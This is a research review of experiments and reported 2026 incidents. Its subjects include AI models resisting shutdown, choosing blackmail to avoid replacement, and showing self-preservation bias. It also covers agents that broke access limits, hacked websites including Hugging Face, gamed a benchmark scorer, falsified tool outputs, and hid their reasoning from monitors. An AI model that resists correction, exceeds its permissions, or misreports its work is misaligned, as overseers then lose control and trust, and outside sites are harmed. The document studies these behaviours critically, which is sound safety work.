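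Palisade then published a longer paper covering thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of Palisade's runs. Instructing the models in the user's prompt to comply with a shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if doing so interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%, and telling it that this instruction took priority over all others lowered the rate to 2%.

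These rates fit the muddle explanation well for GPT-5 and o3, since one instruction nearly removed the behaviour. Grok 4's 67% fits it badly, because the prompt had already settled the conflict between the shutdown and the task. A strong tendency to finish the task seems a likelier explanation for Grok 4. Neither result gives much support to a survival drive, because more emphatic wording should not suppress one so easily.

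Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, one model out of thirteen. That understates it a little, given codex-mini's 47% resistance rate in the earlier tests. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, which describes a one-week replication from December 2025, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini also resisted in 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs with an instruction to allow the shutdown. The replication found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs, then in none of another 100 with DeepMind's wording. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported resistance by a model controlling a robot. Explicit instructions again reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

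### Threatening the model

A more direct way to look for a survival drive is to make the shutdown worse for the model without changing the task. When Palisade warned some models that the machine held their only copy and that they would "never run again", every model it tested resisted substantially more. But DeepMind's warning about wiping and replacement had no effect once the instructions were clear. A reader of Palisade's post also found that adding the line about never running again made no appreciable difference when the prompt awarded points for allowing the shutdown.

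So the threat seems to matter only when the instructions leave some room for interpretation. Either a mild preference for running or a tendency to play along with a melodramatic story would produce this pattern, and Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional. The DeepMind warning is ambiguous in another way, because it also gives the model a reason to comply. Thorstad reads it as an explanation of why the operator wants the shutdown.

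Better evidence for a survival drive comes from outside this environment. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post pointed to a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which models learned that a company planned to replace them and that they could blackmail the executive responsible. Most still chose blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared their priorities, so an unfinished task could not explain their behavior. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews that experiment and one other, and concludes that they cannot yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

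In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) kept the facts fixed and changed only the model's role. They showed 23 models the test scores of an installed AI system and a slightly better candidate, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered 1,000 such questions twice, once as the installed system and once as the candidate. The researchers counted how often a model, on the same question, advised against switching when it was the installed system but in favor of switching when it was the candidate. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, and most models exceeded 40%.

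This is a neat design because a model that prefers the better system, or wants to avoid the trouble of switching, should give the same advice in both roles. But a model that argues for whichever side it has been given would also score highly. One could separate this explanation from self-preservation by casting the model as a salesman for the installed system, with nothing to lose if the customer switches. If the model is just as biased in that role, that would suggest the models are taking sides rather than trying to survive.

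### Newer models and doubts about who is asking

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) suggests yet another motive. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and looked at how a model responded. It ran 63,000 of these tests on seven recent models, using two programming benchmarks and a set of real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the operator. They failed to stop in 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench, 0.8% on the other benchmark and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at or below 1.1% on both benchmarks.

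These rates are not comparable with Palisade's, because a model failed here if it kept working or asked for a delay, even without interfering with anything. A more useful comparison is with the results Biyani and colleagues got without the signature check. Without it, the failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen, but hardly changed for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent that reads files and web pages has good reason to distrust an unsigned order to stop, because an outsider may have planted it. When the researchers planted such orders in the data, Fable 5 obeyed 1 of 32 and Gemini obeyed 26.

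Fable 5's behaviour therefore looks more like caution about the source than reluctance to stop. The comparison is imperfect, because the version with signatures also spelled out the possible responses and reminded the model that it could check the request. Caution also can't explain every refusal, since 60.8% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 checked one request, learned that it was authentic, and asked to postpone the shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. This resembles how Palisade's models behaved with their maths problems, although Biyani and colleagues warn that stated reasons do not establish a motive.

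### What a chimpanzee called Nim has to do with it

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that much research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want, has been careless. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this for a new compound word. Herbert Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

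Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In the well-known story of GPT-4 hiring a worker online and falsely telling him it was blind, a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing, and nobody has published the full transcript. They also complain of missing control conditions. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, but the model may just have been playing badly.

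They argue that the cover story is what makes shutdown tests seem menacing. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and also learns that another is better. Nobody is alarmed if it wavers between them, but formally it is doing the same thing as a model that wavers between finishing its problems and shutting down. This is a fair objection to Palisade's first results, and the DeepMind test is the sort of control needed to address it. The objection is weaker when a model resists shutdown after the prompt has specified which instruction takes priority.

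They also object to mentalistic language, such as saying that a model "pretends" or is "willing" to do harm. A model's conduct in a contrived story may not predict its conduct elsewhere, just as an actor's convincing performance as a gangster does not show what he wants offstage. But some talk of motives is still reasonable. "It wants to finish the task" implied a prediction, which could have failed, about what would happen once the task was over.

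The usual answer to such criticism, made by several readers of the Palisade and DeepMind posts, is that dangerous behavior matters whatever the motive. Anecdotes are also enough for some purposes, since a single documented refusal disproves a developer's claim that a model always stops when told to.

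## An inquiry from public logs into OpenAI's agents on a wiki

Palisade and its critics could rerun the shutdown tests because they had the prompts and could query the models. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found thousands of messages that agents had left for each other on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They could not rerun what the agents had done, because they had only the messages and the site's logs and did not know which model had written the messages, what instructions it had or who was running it.

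Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and Byrd is a former quantitative trader, as Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* for Reuters. Byrd and a third author, Spencer Kitts, were contractors for Nightingale, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*. The fourth author, Thomas Larsen, co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. On 4 September they published their findings and data at collusion.wiki. They counted about 18,000 posts by agents, roughly 17,000 of them on DseWiki and the rest on other sites.

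### What the agents did

The researchers worked out the agents' task from the posts. Each agent had to look up the answers to a series of questions, usually five, such as how common tobacco use was in the United States in 1990. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then about 43 minutes in which it could search the web without knowing what would come next. After that, agents had very little time per question, in one case 65 seconds. Knowing the next question in advance was therefore very useful, and many agents got questions that others had already answered. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

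The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, on a site other than DseWiki. They began posting useful links on DseWiki on 24 May. On 16 June they started to coordinate in large numbers. Over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits, more than one a minute. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, and the only later edits date from 1 and 2 July.

The posts show that agents asked each other for answers, pooled their results, discussed how the task worked and shared ways around their restrictions. Some posed as one of the wiki's administrators. A real administrator tried to delete the posts but could not keep up.

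### Whose agents they were

When the researchers began, the posts could have come from people pretending to be agents, from another company's agents, from a customer using OpenAI's models, or from OpenAI itself.

About half the names that the agents gave themselves referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". This suggests that they weren't another company's agents, which would normally have no reason to use OpenAI's name, but the evidence is weak because anyone can type a name and language models sometimes get their own developer wrong. The names also don't show whether OpenAI or one of its customers was running the agents. The speed and volume of the posts are better evidence against human pranksters, although a prankster could have written a program. The dates in the names don't show when the posts were made, because each agent had apparently been told that it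 was running on a different, randomly chosen day.

The server logs are harder to fake. Every request to a website comes from an IP address, a number that identifies a connection to the internet, and the site that hosts DseWiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses. Of the roughly 17,000 edits that the researchers attributed to agents, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, which rents out computing power. The edits are therefore unlikely to have come from individual pranksters at home or from an AI company that runs its agents in its own data centres. OpenAI relies on Azure more than any other leading AI company does, but Azure has many other customers, and any of them could have produced the same figure.

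Within several minutes of an edit from Azure, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI lists as belonging to ChatGPT's tool for opening web pages. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from this tool in June alone. The pattern of edits followed by requests is the strongest evidence that the agents were not another company's, because those could have written to the wiki from Azure but would probably not have read it back through OpenAI's tool. Agents that an OpenAI customer built on OpenAI's models might have done so.

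From 21 June, the wiki also had visits from 13 new addresses in blocks that a public registry lists under OpenAI's name. These visitors browsed as people do, and the researchers counted them as employees. They also counted visitors from another 42 addresses as employees, based on similar behaviour rather than the registry. The agents stopped posting the day after the visits began, probably because OpenAI intervened.

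The visits are good evidence that people at OpenAI knew about the posts, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was running the agents. If a customer had been running them, OpenAI's staff might also have looked at the pages and then cut the customer off, or the run might have ended on schedule. It now looks unlikely that the agents stopped suddenly because the wiki's administrator had found a way to keep them out, since similar requests on an unrelated service, the website scanner urlquery.net, collapsed on the same day. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported this collapse in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, an investigation led by the research lab Transluce.

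The hardest possibility to exclude is that a customer ran the agents. The researchers' main argument against this is that the agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, a scale that would be unusual and expensive for anyone outside an AI company. (One agent could have used several names, so this is not a count of agents.) The researchers also could not find the task among public tests, and they thought OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked at least one of the things the agents tried. That last point assumes the safeguards work as intended. A rich customer with its own private tests would still fit the evidence, but such a customer would be very unusual.

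### What OpenAI confirmed and disputed

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own. The attribution from network records was therefore right, which is encouraging, though this is one case with unusually good logs. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch* notes that the company confirmed only the origin of the activity and did not comment on details such as the impersonation of an administrator. According to CTech, OpenAI also did not immediately say what it had known or why it had waited for the report before discussing the incident.

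A day earlier, OpenAI had told Reuters that it could not respond properly to a report it had not been allowed to see. It said the activity was unrelated to the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and the researchers also believe that different agents were responsible. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, described the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki as attempted hacking, and OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI also denied that its legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation, a claim Seetharaman and Satter attributed to people familiar with the matter.

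By 10 September, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The volunteers could read the posts on most of the other sites but could not tell who was running the agents. They had found some of the sites by searching for names and phrases from DseWiki. This is a good way to find candidates, but a shared phrase is weaker evidence of origin than an address, because any agent that had read the wiki could have picked up the phrase there.

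### Why the agents did it

The administrator unintentionally tested the agents' intent by starting to delete pages. Some agents then made backup pages, and at least one told readers where to look if the original vanished. An agent keeping notes for itself would have had little reason to tell others where to find them. So these agents were acting, at least in part, to keep the information available to others.

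Why they wanted this is much less clear. They may have been after a higher score, or simply trying to answer the questions by any means available. Later agents may also have been following instructions they found on the wiki. They were reading pages where earlier agents had asked for answers, and such requests can influence an agent in the same way as text planted by an outsider. The 17,000 edits therefore shouldn't be counted as 17,000 independent decisions to cheat, since a few inventive agents and many imitators could have left much the same record.

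A resampling experiment could test these explanations, for instance by removing the other agents' requests from the page or telling the agent that nobody would score the round. But it would require the model and the original prompts, which the researchers did not have.

The researchers say that the agents' chain of thought, which only OpenAI has, would probably provide much more evidence about the agents' motives and strategy. Outsiders have little power to obtain such material. The investigators of the July attack worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, but Representative Casar's office complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested about the July incidents. Chain of thought may also become less informative. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that the company itself had described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable",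 with signs that it hid its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored.

### Training or testing

The researchers do not know whether the agents were in training or being tested. If the agents copied answers during a test, their scores would be too high, but the model would not change. If they copied answers in training and were rewarded for correct answers, the training would have made the model more likely to copy again.

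Giving many agents the same questions makes sense for both training and testing. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the run as probably an internal test of hacking ability, but the questions in the posts are about topics such as tobacco use and university statistics. In a separate incident on 18 June, an OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, the Australian government said this model was in training. That makes training a little more plausible for the wiki agents, since the dates overlap and both tasks involved looking things up, but OpenAI could have been training some agents and testing others.

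Cable and colleagues also looked for signs of learning over a longer period. In November 2025, agents seemed to use urlquery.net just to look up information. By March 2026 they were finding ways around limits on their access, and in May and June some of them tried to hack websites. Cable and colleagues say this progression is consistent with learning over one or more training runs but does not prove it. They are also less sure that the agents in November were the same as the later ones. A newer model or harder questions could produce the same progression without any agent having been rewarded for its earlier behaviour.

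### What the wiki did not keep

The researchers used DseWiki's edit history to rebuild pages and read many of the deleted posts. But DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and Fractal, another site the agents used, saves only those longer than 100, so a few deleted pages can't be recovered.

These gaps affect some kinds of posts more than others. A bare answer to a question could easily fit into 64 characters, and so could a reply saying that somebody else's answer had worked. The surviving record may therefore understate how often agents exchanged answers, and it is a poor guide to how much the exchanges helped them. The wiki also would not have saved an objection such as "Stop, this is cheating", so nobody can conclude from the surviving posts that every agent went along with the scheme.

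Urlquery.net's public records have a different gap, because account holders can keep their scans private. Agents tried to register an account in June. Cable and colleagues found no successful hack in the public scans, but they say they cannot rule one out in private scans or elsewhere.

### Agents on government websites

Those public scans included attempts to hack three providers of public data. On 30 September, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added two government agencies to the list of targets, using records from a Portuguese web archive. It found no case of the agents obtaining non-public information. The evidence tying these five cases to OpenAI varies considerably.

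| Target | Date in 2026 | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | No direct link to the wiki agents |
| Data USA, a site for public US data | 28 May | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki agents |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki agents |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | More than 10,000 requests with a tag beginning "oai" |
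| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Similar tactics; no confident attribution |

In the Education Department case, agents made more than 200,000 requests, including one crude and unsuccessful attempt at hacking. Nearly all of the requests with the "oai" tag fit a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of search problems published by Google. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of racial harassment or bullying. The agents had apparently been asked to find a statistic, and nobody seems to have asked them to hack anything. But without seeing the agents' reasoning, Cable and colleagues could not determine the purpose of a series of odd requests in the 40 seconds before the hacking attempt.

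Identifying the task so precisely makes it harder, in one respect, to tell who ran the agents. The wiki researchers had taken the absence of a matching public test as a sign that the agents belonged to OpenAI. That argument does not apply here because anyone can download DeepSearchQA. Someone could also invent a tag as easily as a name. OpenAI was still investigating this case when Outlook India reported on it. By then, the company had confirmed that its agents had visited two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and had obtained public Census Bureau data in a way the Bureau had not intended.

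The evidence for attributing the activity to OpenAI is weakest in the Canadian case. The Portuguese archive recorded 899 requests connected with a search for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them carried an attack. Cable and colleagues saw the same kind of aggressive search for obscure data that they had attributed to OpenAI elsewhere, but declined to attribute this one confidently. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* later listed an October report by volunteers in which models from other developers, including Grok 4.5, tried to get past restrictions on websites while working on public benchmarks. If models from several companies behave like this when they can't find an answer, similar tactics are weak evidence of whose agent was responsible. Two other October entries on the list are marked "Model and operator unknown".

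A site's operator can sometimes see more than the public logs show. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis and sent its servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that the foundation discovered this itself. The times of the Canadian requests are known, but only OpenAI can compare them with a record of what its agents were doing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company is reviewing petabytes of activity logs and taking the most severe cases first, so it may not get to the 13 failed attacks on an archive for some time.

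## The Hugging Face attack and motives read from transcripts

The people who studied the wiki could only guess what its agents had been thinking, because only OpenAI had the chain of thought. In another incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This time the company let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, read the agents' transcripts in its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) present their conclusions in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and explain, at unusual length, why parts of them might be wrong.

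### One week in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a test program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

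Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the specified way. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags by other means, but they didn't submit them. They had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag.

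The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had a way to get the test answers, but they thought they lacked a way to make an illegitimate answer look legitimate. Nobody could have inferred this without knowing their false belief about the scorer, so someone who saw only the attack would probably have misread it. An early account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, gave the goal as stealing solutions to the test. That was a natural guess, since the agents were taking a test and had broken into a company full of datasets.

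### What the investigators could read

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered only about 30% of the activity.

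For the third visit, the company used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300, all with raw chain of thought and many millions of tokens long. The investigators repeated their check with 100 messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and probably the right agent for six more.

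The change of rule matters for any claim about motive, because transcripts chosen for signs of a break-in will make every agent look bent on breaking in and will leave out the agents that read the board and stayed away. The change also affected the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of their own records. Cotra told The New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days, which suggests that a report written after the original two-day visit would have gotten a good deal wrong.

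They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, they used moments when an agent happened to see a clock to reconstruct when each action took place. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, and less to steal answers. Part of their evidence comes from the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An AI model read these agents' transcripts and tagged the reasons each agent expressed.

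| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get at the scorer or learn about it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| To see what turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The first two rows hardly differ, so the tags alone don't support the conclusion. The model also chose a main reason for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Even these categories can overlap, because an agent might want records of other attempts to see how they were scored. The investigators had no time to check the tags closely.

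The order of events is more convincing. The attack grew out of a project to trick the scorer, at a time when the agents could already produce flags and many were sure their tasks were impossible. One of the main organisers hoped Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs in the test, which would have let the agents swap those programs for easier ones. It sent others to look for a connection and seems to have lost interest when they found none, although its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have stopped running. An agent that wanted answer keys would have had no reason to care about that connection.

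The conclusion would be weaker if agents had searched the stolen data for their own task, kept what they found and left, because it would then look more likely that they attacked to get answers. Wijk and colleagues describe roughly the opposite, with agents sharing their discoveries freely, usually for no benefit to their own task. The conclusion would also be weaker if agents had kept attacking after obtaining the scorer's code, but that does not seem to have happened.

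A resampling experiment could help show whether an agent wanted to learn about the scorer or to get solutions. The investigators could return the agent to the moment before it joined the attack and give it the scorer's complete code. It should then lose interest in Hugging Face if it wanted to learn about the scorer, and carry on if it wanted solutions. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

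The agents' written reasons have some credibility because the agents did not seem to be writing for an audience. They were very interested in altering the record of their actions, but a search of all the transcripts found no attempt to manipulate the chain of thought to fool the scorer, and one agent doubted that anybody logged its thoughts. Candid reasons can still be wrong, however. The agents had all been reading the same board, which offered a reason for attacking, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings. Some may have joined because other agents asked them to and then repeated the board's explanation. The reasons given by the 97 agents in the top row are therefore not independent evidence, much as the 17,000 wiki edits were not independent decisions.

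The chain of thought is better for ruling out confusion, which was the main rival explanation in the shutdown experiments. In the samples the investigators checked, agents often acknowledged that no one had intended what they were doing, and none decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

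Some agents also wrecked their own runs to gather information for the others. This is weak evidence of selflessness, because many of them believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, and one judged its own prospects to be "maybe already near zero". Another agent, which still hoped to pass, abandoned a similar experiment because it might spoil its score. Measuring how much these agents would give up for each other would require looking at those that thought they could still pass.

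### Whether they meant to deceive people

The investigators searched for deception on each visit, and on the last they searched the full set of transcripts. Agents reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, but only rarely and weakly about escaping people's notice. When they explained why they wanted to tamper with their transcripts, they always cited the scorer.

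The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face. Agents gave malicious code harmless-sounding descriptions, and one picked a particular stolen credential because its account looked well established and a request from it was more likely to be approved.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, which provided a natural test of the finding. An agent hiding from people should have suspected that people had found it, and perhaps covered its tracks. Wijk and colleagues quote three agents' reactions. One thought its credential had expired, one blamed an overloaded service, and one considered telling the board that its credential no longer worked. These reactions support the finding, though there are only three of them.

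The finding is weaker evidence about intent than it may appear. An agent that doesn't expect a person to look has no reason to think about deceiving one, and these agents expected a program to look. Intent, as defined here, depends on what they would have done if they had expected a human reader, and the transcripts contain few moments when they did. Among about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting people to the misconduct. None did, some because they thought it wasn't their job and some because they saw no way to do it. Indifference to people would explain this just as well as a wish to hide the misconduct from them.

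There is also the practical point that a transcript doctored to fool a program will fool a person too.

### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, or more than 7%, contain false tool outputs that an agent deliberately produced. The transcripts correctly record these outputs as the tool calls returned them, so a transcript can contain false information even if nobody has altered it.

Wijk and colleagues think the damage was small. In every case they found, an agent was obviously testing whether the technique worked, and its preparations were visible in the transcript. They found no agent that had used false outputs on a large scale to achieve something else.

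Changing entries after the fact would have been more serious. Many agents tried to, and some edited logs they could reach, but the investigators' transcripts did not come from those logs. The investigators saw no successful edit of the source records and nothing close to one. They argue that if agents had learned to erase evidence completely, there should be cases between the crude tests and a perfect cover-up. This is reasonable given how many agents were trying, because early attempts usually fail and the failures should be visible. The argument is weaker for the message board, because agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that held it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but can't rule it out.

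The records also have accidental gaps. Most transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment crashed and restarted, and some end early. The investigators estimate they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The best way to check a doubtful record is to compare it with one that somebody else kept. The transcripts match Hugging Face's report that it cut off the agents on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for many technical details of the break-in. Nobody outside OpenAI had a second copy of the agents' reasoning, so the account of the agents' motives could not be checked in this way.

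### An AI reader that believed what it read

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The agents searched every transcript for a dozen kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read the passages the agents picked out and some random ones.

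GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. "I would say that the dominant thing was it was very credulous," Wijk told The New York Times about its reading of the transcripts. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board.

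A credulous reader is a particular problem for the finding about deception, because that finding depends on the reader having found little. The reader did miss some deception. The first search did not pick up the falsified tool outputs, and a later search designed to find them overlooked those of the agent that had founded the message board. An investigator could measure how much the reader misses by slipping in transcripts whose deceptions she already knows and counting how many it catches, as in an auditing game.

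The table of motives has a similar weakness, because a reader that accepts whatever reasons an agent gives will report them as the agent's motives. Checking a random 30 of the 100 transcripts by hand would have helped. If the investigators had agreed with the tags every time, they could have been about 95% confident that the tags were wrong for no more than 10% of the agents.

The investigators also worried that their AI readers had exaggerated how organised the agents were. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the agents had built "a sprawling hierarchy". This was partly right, since the most prominent organiser handed out hundreds of assignments, but those made up only about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had ever received work that originated with it.

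Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to protect the agents it was reading about, which would be worse than gullibility. They noticed no instance of this, but doubt they would have noticed if it had happened. Having a model from another developer read the same transcripts would have been a useful check on both problems, although that model might well be gullible too.

### Whose investigation it was

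OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material dated from the final week. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and that they compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, but the scope excluded both. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators could therefore address what the agents did and, to some extent, why, but not what such agents would do next.

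OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the chain of thought, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI cut nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. One cut they note concerns how the main model was trained and used, which a reader would want to know to judge where the motive came from.

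Some readers objected that the investigation was not independent in any normal sense. OpenAI had chosen the dates and the questions, could edit the result and would decide whether to invite the same people again. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He considers the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems more important for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that outsiders inspect nuclear and aviation systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

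The investigators call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praise OpenAI for letting outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way. The company also gave them more data when they reported that most of the activity was missing, though it could have refused. The investigators took no payment apart from having their computing covered, but they acknowledge feeling pressure because a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

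I think both sides are right about different things. The report is credible about the week it covers, because the investigators tested how complete their data was and published plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. But it is limited by the questions OpenAI ruled out, and careful work on the permitted week could not fill those gaps.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR had described a more ambitious kind of inquiry on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Besides establishing what happened, the investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of training and judge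 whether the planned fix would remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

| What METR's proposal asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the board |
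| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining with parts of the data removed | None, for the same reason |

The missing rows could distinguish between the likely causes. Training may have rewarded agents for cheating on impossible tasks, or taught them to treat requests from other agents as instructions. Either could lead an agent to join the attack. A search of the training data could show how often each had happened, and retraining a model without one of them would show whether the behaviour depended on it. Such experiments are expensive, but without them OpenAI can't be sure it has done more than close this particular route to Hugging Face.

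### Forty-four earlier incidents

Similar cases preceded the July attack. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which appeared in May. The accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent exceeded its authority and took some step to conceal it, and in five the concealment could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

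According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is some evidence that agents don't have goals of their own that persist across sessions, since such power would be useful for pursuing them.

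The July agents fit the pattern, even though their project outlasted individual runs. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, which took over the work. This handover required a written record, but neither agent needed a lasting goal. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and by 8 July new agents had started others. Something the runs had in common, such as the model or the impossible tasks, seems to have been enough to produce the behaviour again without the old record.

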